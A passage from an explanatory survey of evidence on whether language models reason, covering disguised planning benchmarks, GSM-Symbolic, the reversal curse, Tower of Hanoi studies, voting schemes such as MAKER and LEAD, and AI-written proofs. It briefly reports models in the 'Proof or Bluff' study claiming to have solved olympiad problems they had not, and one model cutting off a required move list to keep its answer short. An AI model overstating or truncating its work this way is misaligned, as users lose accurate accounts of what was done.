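Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, ran a similar test on newer models. They generated 45 new problems for each of eight puzzles and used a program to check every plan. The problems were much harder, with up to 477 blocks, so the scores can't be compared with those from the earlier test. The relevant result is the drop in scores from the original problems to the reworded ones.

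| Problems solved out of 360 | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program | 234 | 234 |

If the two runs were independent, chance alone would typically make them differ by about 13 problems. So Gemini's drop of 14 could be mostly luck, but GPT-5's drop of 53 is too large to be explained that way.

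Gemini's chain of thought showed that it often worked out which puzzle was behind the random strings, but only for four of the eight puzzles, including Blocksworld. The number of problems it solved fell by seven both for those four puzzles and for the other four (from 104 to 97 and from 141 to 134), so recognising old puzzles can't be the main reason for its success. It also wrote much longer chains of thought for the disguised problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Random strings are harder to keep track of than words and would slow a person down too.

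Results on the original Mystery Blocksworld vary more. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested models on 50 of the benchmark's problems in three runs. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0 per cent and GPT-5.4 solved 33.3 per cent. The GPT-5.4 figure is suspicious, because that model averaged about 28 per cent on four PlanBench tasks while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77 per cent. Its low score may reflect how the team ran it more than its ability. A language model marked the answers, and its score for the same Mystery Blocksworld answers varied by 6 points over three markings.

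When GPT-5.4 only had to translate the disguised problems into a formal language, and could use error messages to correct its translations, a conventional planner solved all of them. So the model could work out the logical form of the problems despite the strange wording, even in a test where it mostly failed to find a plan itself.

### New numbers in school problems

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, did the best-known test of changed numbers. The team, mostly at Apple, took 100 questions from GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and gave the resulting 5,000 questions to 25 models. In another version, they added a detail that had no effect on the answer. Some of the results, in per cent:

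| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that changing the numbers in a problem lowered models' scores more than changing the names did. They suggested that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. But GPT-4o, one of the strongest models they tested, scored almost as well after either change.

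Benchmark leakage may also explain the drop in the other models, as Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested. If test questions get into the training data, a model can recall answers instead of working them out. Suppose a model can solve 80 per cent of such problems by reasoning and has also memorised the answers to a quarter of the original questions. It will score 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8, or 85 per cent, on the originals and 80 per cent on the new versions. The score drops five points because the model can no longer use memorised answers, although it reasons equally well on both versions.

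For many of the models, there may have been no real drop. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the open models and accounted for some questions being harder than others. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained somewhat larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder without changing the logic. After accounting for the larger numbers, the change remained significant for only four models.

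Mirzadeh and colleagues found significant drops in most models because they treated each score on the 100 original questions as exact. For a model that gets 87 of them right, the standard error is about 3.4 points. Desi Ivanova and colleagues raised this objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under Ivanova's assumptions.

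A large drop of this kind is unlikely in newer models. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5 gave acceptable answers to about 98 per cent of ordinary word problems.

### Details that make no difference

The irrelevant details caused far more errors. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted them and answered 185. Another question included the current prices of some school supplies and the irrelevant fact that they had been 10 per cent lower last year. The correct total was $291, but o1-preview took off 10 per cent and answered $261.90.

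A possible defence is that school problems rarely mention a number for no reason, so a model may reasonably treat the five small kiwis as relevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this idea with GPT-4o and two newer models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not published its questions with irrelevant details, so Opus wrote new ones. The models' scores dropped about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the 945 added details as truly irrelevant. On the questions with those details, the drop was between 0 and 2 percentage points, which is not statistically significant.

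The effect also vanished for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the improvement came from choosing different questions rather than from better models. The selection rather favoured the models. GPT-5.5 rejected a question that gave a current price and mentioned that the items had been on sale for €12 each last month, although a careful reader would ignore last month's price. If GPT-5.5 mostly kept details that are easy to dismiss, the test became easier as well as fairer. The sample of 117 questions is small. Even if the details had caused no errors, the rule of three would only show that they cause errors in fewer than about one in 39 questions.

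So current models can ignore a detail that is clearly irrelevant to the question, but they often act on one that might be relevant. This is weak evidence that they can't reason. It could still be a problem in practice, because people who describe their symptoms to a chatbot include details that may or may not matter. A doctor would ask about these details, while a model that guesses instead will sometimes be wrong.

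Newer models have a similar weakness with problems that call for judgement about the situation described. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* found that GPT-5 gave acceptable answers to 80 per cent of a classic set of such problems and to 98 per cent of ordinary ones. When a question made no sense, o3 still calculated an answer 29 per cent of the time.

Putting an abstract problem into a realistic context also lowers scores. *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026) tested dozens of open models, including many trained to reason, and accuracy fell sharply for all kinds. Larger models did better, but they still scored lower on the contextual problems than on the abstract ones. This is a less pure test than changing names, because the model must first work out which mathematical problem the description contains. But most problems outside a classroom require this step.

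### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a language model trained on the statement "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" doesn't learn the reverse, which follows from it, that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. They made up facts about people who don't exist and trained GPT-3 on 30 wordings of each. When the description came first in training, the model gave the right name for a description in 96.7 per cent of tests, but the right description for a name in only 0.1 per cent. When the name came first, it was right in 50.0 per cent of tests in the trained direction and in none in reverse. Larger models and more training examples did not help.

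"The Reversal Curse" reports a similar result for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parents it had named, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. A likely reason is that texts about Tom Cruise sometimes mention his mother, while few texts start with her.

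Models can reverse a statement when it is in the prompt. GPT-4, for example, could read "A is B" and conclude "B is A". The failure to reverse facts learned in training therefore comes from how training stores them rather than from how a model reasons about a statement in its prompt.

The gap is now smaller for real facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of facts when asked directly and 74 per cent when asked in reverse. Its questions differ from those about celebrities' parents, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable. Letting models reason before answering narrowed the gap. When they only had to verify an answer, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, which suggests that the models had stored the connection but couldn't always retrieve it.

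The underlying effect remains, however. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) trained a model on 100 invented marriages, each stated in one direction only, and its accuracy in the other direction stayed at zero. Adding training examples about each person's own identity, such as who the wife of Alice's husband is, raised that accuracy to nearly 50 per cent.

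Developers can also train on text in both orders. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) did this by reversing the training text while keeping names intact. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that the gap almost disappears when a model sees both orders. But in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), models that had learned to answer in both directions seemed to store each fact as two separate entries. That fits the critics' view that training fills in missing cases without teaching the general rule.

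A fair test needs statements that stay true when reversed, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. "A sparrow is a bird" doesn't imply that a bird is a sparrow, so a model that reversed every sentence would be wrong more often. People's memories also depend on direction to some extent, since most people find it hard to recite the alphabet backwards. But anyone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can usually answer when asked who the first woman in space was.

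### Conclusions that clash with belief

People's reasoning is sensitive to content too. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The right choice is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. About one person in ten gets this right. Many more do when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that beer drinkers must be over a certain age, although the logic is the same.

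Andrew Lampinen and colleagues compared people and models on this puzzle and two other tasks in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022). Both did well on simple inferences, whatever the content. On syllogisms, such as the earlier argument that penguins can fly because all birds can, both were clearly better when the logic agreed with their beliefs about the world. Both found Wason's puzzle hardest. The models were generally more accurate on it than people, but familiar content made a bigger difference to their accuracy.

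The content of a problem also affects how people reason, so a system affected by it may still be reasoning. That doesn't help someone who needs every step to be valid. A lawyer or engineer who knows about the bias can write an argument out in symbols and check it, and a model needs some equivalent.

These experiments predate reasoning models, so they don't show whether a long chain of thought removes the bias. Gemini's results on disguised planning problems are encouraging, but those problems test something slightly different. Replacing familiar words with random strings only removes the help those words give, while an absurd conclusion pushes a solver towards the wrong answer.

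### Models with known training data

Outsiders rarely know whether a reworded problem is new to a commercial model. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) avoided this difficulty by training language models from scratch on artificial tasks, so the researchers knew exactly what the models had seen. They then changed the task, the length of the reasoning or the format of the question. Chains of thought worked on problems like the training examples but broke down on others, and the paper concludes that such reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

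These models, however, were trained very narrowly, like Marcus's copying network. The broadly trained model in Ran-Milo and colleagues' experiment did well on equations harder than those it was trained on. Large models also solved planning problems written in random strings, which is more than one would expect from the mirage account, although nobody outside the companies knows how closely their training data resembled those problems.

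### How much a drop matters

Any real drop in score shows that wording affects a model, but how much ability remains depends on how the new score compares with guessing. Llama's fall from 62.6 to 0.8 per cent took it to about the level of guessing, since a random sequence of moves almost never solves a puzzle. GPT-4o's fall from 94.9 to 63.1 per cent left it far above that level, since a random number is hardly ever the answer to a word problem. The irrelevant details caused it to make mistakes on about a third of the questions, and it worked out most of the others correctly. On a test with yes-or-no answers, guessing gives 50 per cent, so a score of 63 per cent would show very little ability.

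The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) collects many studies of such failures and deliberately does not address whether models reason as people do. Like the reports on Waymo's incidents, it doesn't show how often users will encounter the mistakes or whether the next model will still make them. Marcus claims that newer networks fail in the same way as older ones. His claim holds up for facts learned in one direction, holds less and less for renamed actions, and does not hold for changed numbers.

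A small drop in accuracy can still matter to someone who needs reliable answers. A fall from 95 to 90 per cent doubles the number of errors. In an argument of 20 steps, if errors are independent and each step is right 95 per cent of the time, the whole argument is right 36 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step, this falls to 12 per cent.

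## Tests that make a logic puzzle longer

The last section's calculation for a 20-step argument applies to a task of any length. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. When each step has a 99 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing 100 steps without error is 37 per cent, and for 500 steps it is less than 1 per cent. The chance falls to half after about 0.69/(1 − p) steps, which is 69 steps at 99 per cent and 693 at 99.9 per cent. A model that makes one-tenth as many errors per step can therefore complete a task about ten times as long with the same chance of success, which helps explain why the tasks models can complete have grown longer so quickly.

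The formula is only a first approximation, because a language model's errors are not independent. A model will do better than pⁿ if it notices a mistake and goes back, but it may do worse if it continues from a wrong result, since its earlier mistakes become part of the text it reads before writing the next step.

Nouha Dziri and colleagues used multi-digit multiplication as an early test in *Faith and Fate* (2023). Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes n² single-digit products, plus additions and carries. Going from two digits to five raises the number of products from 4 to 25 but requires no new rule, so a system that had learned the procedure should only need more time. Dziri and colleagues argued that errors accumulate over these steps and that this is a basic limit of language models.

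### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known test of this kind came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that can grow without any change in their rules:

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
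| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there too | 11 for n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a required stack | Roughly proportional to n |

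To move n disks in Tower of Hanoi, a player has to move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves needed and adds one.

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with similar models that answer without a long chain of thought. The main pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They collected 25 answers per model for each puzzle size, and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked every move, and one wrong move made the whole answer wrong.

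On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found the right answer early, then explored wrong ones. They did clearly better on medium-sized puzzles, but on larger ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero or close to it. Claude solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks nearly every time, but its success rate collapsed at about eight.

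Two other results attracted as much attention. The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to write shorter ones, although they had plenty of tokens left. This effect was strongest in o3-mini. When Shojaee and colleagues put an algorithm for the puzzle in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same size. Marcus wrote about the study in the Guardian, under the headline "When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do".

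Shojaee and colleagues took the collapse as a sign that the models had not developed a general ability to solve such problems. But in Tower of Hanoi, a small and constant error rate would also produce a sudden drop:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% a move | Success at 99.9% a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
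| 12 | 4,095 | Practically 0 | 2% |

A person who understood the puzzle perfectly but made one mistake in every hundred moves would show the same sudden drop. The drop is therefore weak evidence about whether a model understands the puzzle, but good evidence that nobody should rely on the model for a list of 255 moves.

Comparing the puzzles gives the critics a better argument. The models solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles of about 100 moves more than half the time, which implies a success rate of at least 99.3 per cent per move. At that rate, they should have solved an 11-move puzzle about 93 per cent of the time. But they mostly failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Claude typically made its first mistake around the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them in training. This fits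 Marcus's claim that networks do well on what resembles their training examples.

The result about the algorithm is less convincing than it looks. For Tower of Hanoi, the prompt contained a procedure that determines each move, although following it means keeping track of many unfinished sub-tasks. For Checker Jumping, the prompt contained a search procedure that tries every legal move and backs up from dead ends. This procedure doesn't specify which move is correct, so a model that followed it would still have had to do most of the searching itself.

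### Impossible puzzles and output limits

Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, correctly pointing out that River Crossing has no solution when six or more pairs must cross in a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had included such cases and counted every answer to them as a failure.

Lawsen also argued that listing every move can exceed the models' output limits. At about ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens fit about 6,400 moves, enough for 12 disks but not 13. But the models already failed at eight disks, where a full list takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts this, and suggests that the models stopped early to keep their answers short. In someone else's repeat of the test, one model wrote "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early may explain some of the short answers, but not the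 wrong moves. With eight disks, the first wrong move usually came after only 40 or 50 of the 255 moves required.

Lawsen also asked models to write a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution instead of listing the moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote short programs that solve the puzzle for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" but gives no success rates, and calls the tests preliminary because there was no money for enough trials. Lawsen also credits Claude Opus with most of the writing and corrected an error in an earlier version's token calculation. These problems don't affect the point about impossible puzzles, which anyone can check. But the program test is little more than an anecdote, and Tower of Hanoi is such a common programming exercise that a model could have written the program from memory.

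Shojaee and colleagues later revised their paper. They removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, and noted that the models had mostly failed well before those sizes. To test whether random errors caused the failures, they made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable next token. It did slightly worse, and with eight disks it failed every time, compared with an 18.2 per cent success rate when tokens were chosen randomly. Random token choice was therefore not the main cause of the failures, at least for that model.

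They defend the ban on programs by comparing the models to students in a mathematics exam. A teacher who sets an integral already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student can work it out, so using software would defeat the purpose. This is reasonable for a study of how models reason, but someone who only needs the right moves is better off with a model that writes a program.

### Smaller portions and newer models

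Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times for each setting. To keep each output short in Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position reached so far. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns and exchanged messages, they did worse and began to struggle at four disks. They often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

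This is good evidence that long outputs did not cause all the failures. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the positions had become too complex for the model. But accumulating errors could also explain the result, because the model still has to make 255 correct moves in total, however many requests they are spread over.

River Crossing gave the opposite result. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only puzzles that have a solution, Gemini reliably solved even the one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest was five pairs with a boat for three. In a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, so every actor stays with their own agent. Repeating this gets 100 pairs across in 197 trips with no difficult decisions. Five pairs in a boat for three need fewer trips, but very few sequences work. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor measure of how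 hard a puzzle is for a model or a person.

Newer models can solve harder puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave six models nine kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, at five or six levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80 per cent of the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro Preview more than 70 per cent, while older and smaller models failed at easier levels. GPT-5 Pro passed all six levels of a test that involves finding true-or-false values to satisfy a logical formula. The average success rate still dropped sharply between the third and fourth levels.

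The study is a rough guide at best. It records only a pass, a failure or a collapse at each level, so it can't measure an error rate, and it counts an answer in the wrong format against the model. Its designers also describe the fifth level as beyond the capacity of typical reasoning models, so they partly planned for failure there. At least for Tower of Hanoi, the arithmetic above shows that a sudden drop need not point to pattern matching. The designers argue that it does, because a system that really reasons should get worse gradually. The study dates from April 2026 and doesn't cover models released since then.

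### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) changed how the model is used instead of waiting for a better one. Their system, MAKER, solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a wrong move. They built it mainly at the AI laboratory of the technology company Cognizant, using GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model.

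In MAKER, an ordinary program calls the model separately for each move. Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the new position, and the program copies both into the next prompt, so the model never has to process the full history of the puzzle.

The strategy in the prompt works for any even number of disks. In the standard strategy of this kind, the player moves the smallest disk one peg along on every other move, going from the third peg back to the first. In between, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't move the smallest disk.

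The program also asks for each move several times, counts the answers as votes, and accepts a move once it is k votes ahead of every other. It discards any reply that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because Meyerson and colleagues noticed that confused replies tend to be long. About one in ten of the overlong replies was wrong, compared with roughly one in a thousand of the shorter ones.

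To work out how much the voting helps, suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all wrong votes go to the same wrong move, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right move wins. It contains k more right votes than wrong ones, say a + k right and a wrong, so its probability is

pᵃ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ᵃ

Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and the other way round. The wrong move wins in the new sequence, which has probability

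pᵃ(1 − p)ᵃ⁺ᵏ

The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. The ratio is the same for every such pair, so it is also the ratio between the total chance of a right decision and the total chance of a wrong one. Those two chances add up to 1, which gives

P(right decision) = 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With k = 1, this is just p. With p = 0.99 and 20 disks, larger leads have these effects:

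| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong decision per move | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the required lead from k = 3 to k = 4 votes takes about one more call per move and almost guarantees success. Each vote added to the lead makes wrong decisions about 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3. If GPT-4.1-mini was wrong in about one call in a thousand, the formula gives a 99.9 per cent chance of a perfect run. One perfect run is consistent with that figure but isn't enough to confirm it.

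MAKER's success is a strong argument against the claim that accumulating errors put a fixed limit on what language models can do. Engineers have long built dependable computers and communication links from parts that sometimes fail, by adding redundancy and correcting errors. But MAKER's success depends on three conditions.

Meyerson and colleagues divided the task into steps and supplied the strategy themselves, because they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can devise one. Tower of Hanoi is also unusually easy to divide, since the next move depends only on the position of the disks. The team has tried letting models divide up the multiplication of large numbers themselves, and calls the first results promising.

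For voting to help, the right answer also has to be more likely than any wrong one. If a model gives the right move 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong move otherwise, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its success rate from 40 to 23 per cent, and requiring a larger lead lowers it further.

The formula also treats errors as independent, but in MAKER they were not entirely independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. With the longest replies allowed, Meyerson and colleagues found many more such moves, especially when their program tried to repair badly formatted replies instead of discarding them. One move needed 18 rounds of voting before an answer was far enough ahead to be accepted.

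### Errors that voting can't remove

Checker Jumping shows what happens when errors are far from independent. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models a correct strategy for it, asked for one move at a time and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead, as MAKER does. They also tried a method of their own, called LEAD. GPT-5.2, set to a low level of reasoning effort, solved these shares of the puzzles:

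| Checkers of each colour | Moves | With voting | With LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

Accumulating errors can't explain the results in the voting column, because a model that always succeeds at 224 moves and almost always at 288 should not fail every time at 255. Pushkin and Abbé found that the errors were concentrated on a few hard steps. In the puzzle with 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got most steps right almost every time, but there was at least one step it got wrong more than half the time. More votes don't help on such a step, because most of them are for the wrong answer. Marcus's copying network was an extreme case, since it would have returned 14 every time it was given 15.

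The researchers found that another model, o4-mini, usually chose the right move but then wrote down the new board incorrectly. It tended to leave out a checker in a long row of identical letters, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Language models are known to have trouble copying long runs of the same symbol. In Tower of Hanoi, every disk has its own number, which makes the position easier to copy. With up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8 per cent on every step. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would help, but they have not tested it.

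Part of the failure, then, comes from the notation rather than the logic of the puzzle. This partly defends the models' reasoning but not their reliability, because a user can't know beforehand which harmless-looking notation will cause a model to make the same mistake every time.

LEAD starts with ordinary votes on the next move. If the votes disagree, it has the model write out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, then counts the moves these longer answers give for the disputed step. This works because a step can be hard from one starting point and easy from another. On the hardest step with 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started there, 74 per cent of the time when it started one step earlier, and every time when it started two steps earlier.

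LEAD uses a lot of tokens. With 17 checkers of each colour, it used about 43.5 million for 323 moves, or some 135,000 per move. It also relies on disagreement among the first votes to identify hard steps. But at this size, GPT-5.2's first votes agreed on a wrong answer so often that Pushkin and Abbé had to raise their number from 17 to 70.

Using several different models might be cheaper. The hard steps varied widely between models, so a mistake that one model makes every time may be rare in another. For this puzzle, an even simpler remedy is to let the model choose each move and have a few lines of ordinary code update the board correctly. That would remove the step at which o4-mini made most of its errors, but the researchers excluded this remedy because they wanted to study the models' own abilities.

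## Mathematical proofs written by AI systems

Proof assistants are programs that check each step of a mathematical proof, so they can reject a mistake that a model makes every time, which voting can't remove. AI systems now use proof assistants to produce proofs hundreds of thousands of lines long. These proofs are the best evidence that deep learning can carry out a long chain of valid inferences.

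### How a proof assistant works

In the if-then puzzle from the section on theory, A and B were true and one of the rules was "if A and B, then C". In the proof assistant Lean, the claim and its proof take two lines:

```
theorem puzzle (A B C : Prop) (a : A) (b : B) (r : A ∧ B → C) : C :=
  r ⟨a, b⟩
```

The first line states the claim that C holds, given a proof a of A, a proof b of B, and a rule r that turns proofs of A and B into a proof of C. The second line proves the claim by applying r to a and b. If it had ⟨a, a⟩ instead, Lean would reject it, because r needs a proof of B in second place. A, B and C can be about anything, so Lean's check doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is plausible.

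In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks proofs. Larger tools search for proof steps automatically. These tools may have bugs, but the kernel must also accept the proofs they build. New proofs can refer to Mathlib, a shared library that covers much of the undergraduate curriculum, as Liu (2026) explains in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

### How AlphaProof learned

AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, uses Lean both to check its answers and to produce its training data. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the training:

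1. A language model translates about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean statements.
2. For each statement, a second network proposes steps and searches for a sequence of them that Lean accepts, as a proof of either the statement or its opposite.
3. Every accepted proof becomes training data for the second network.
4. The improved network tries again and can now solve harder problems.

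People have written few formal proofs, but this loop can produce as many correct examples as the developers can pay for. A bad translation in the first step does little harm, because a proof of the changed problem is still a valid proof. The range of difficulty probably matters too, since Ran-Milo and colleagues found that a network may learn nothing from hard problems alone.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school pupils with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, people translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof solved three of them, including one that only five contestants solved. During the contest, it kept training on variations of the problems that it had generated itself. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers scored the solutions 28 out of 42, one point short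 of a gold medal. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, while some of the systems' solutions took up to three days.

### Olympiad proofs in ordinary language

Early reasoning models were much worse at writing proofs without a proof assistant. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 of them on the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad, with four attempts at each. Two judges with olympiad experience marked the proofs for each problem. The best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the eleven averaged 2 or less. Leading models had done about as well as top contestants in competitions that mark only the final number, so a right answer was poor evidence of a valid argument.

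The models also almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know whether they have succeeded. The notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3 stated that it had no rigorous solution. Other language models could not replace the judges, because even when given a marking scheme and a correct solution, they awarded some models up to 22 times as many points as the judges had.

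Four months later, an experimental OpenAI model achieved a gold-medal score of 35 points at the 2025 IMO. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. Former medallists graded them for OpenAI, without the IMO's involvement. The IMO certified the same score for Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think.

Petrov and colleagues consider IMO-type problems about as hard as those of the US olympiad, so easier problems probably don't explain the rise from 30 to 83 per cent of the marks. However, they averaged the scores of four attempts by each model, while the companies each submitted one set of answers. If a company made several attempts and chose the best, its score would overstate the quality of a typical answer. The scores still show that networks could write five correct olympiad proofs without a formal language, which none of the models in the earlier test came close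 to doing.

### Research results in 2026

Olympiad problems have known solutions, but AI systems have since moved on to open questions. Liu's history includes these results:

| Month in 2026 | Result | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|
| February | First Proof, a set of ten lemmas from eleven mathematicians' current research | Experts accepted about five of the solutions by an OpenAI model and six by Google DeepMind's Aletheia |
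| May | OpenAI's disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about equal distances between points in a plane | Nine mathematicians verified and explained it |
| July | A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | Isabelle, another proof assistant, within a day |
| August | Ten results from OpenAI's Astra | Lean, for all ten |
| September | OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, in the version with an outside force | Lean, but critics dispute whether the formal statement matches the informal one |
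| October | OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Lean, for fewer than half of the main results |

The May result impressed even Marcus. "Clearly impressive," Marcus (2026) wrote in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*.

Some answers are easy to confirm without understanding how anyone found them. In August, three researchers working with Claude announced a Hadamard matrix of order 668, the smallest order for which it was not known whether one existed. The matrix is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. A short program can confirm this by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. With a long proof, someone has to check every step.

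In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI tried to measure how common such successes are. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 open problems that he considered significant and difficult. Five models got one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and a solution counted only if Lean accepted it. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved three more.

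This test underestimates how often the models find a proof, because they also have to formalise it. OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's distance conjecture was 18 pages, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked.

OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts on 6 October. They cover 372 groups of related results, and about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It revised fourteen others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs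 to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

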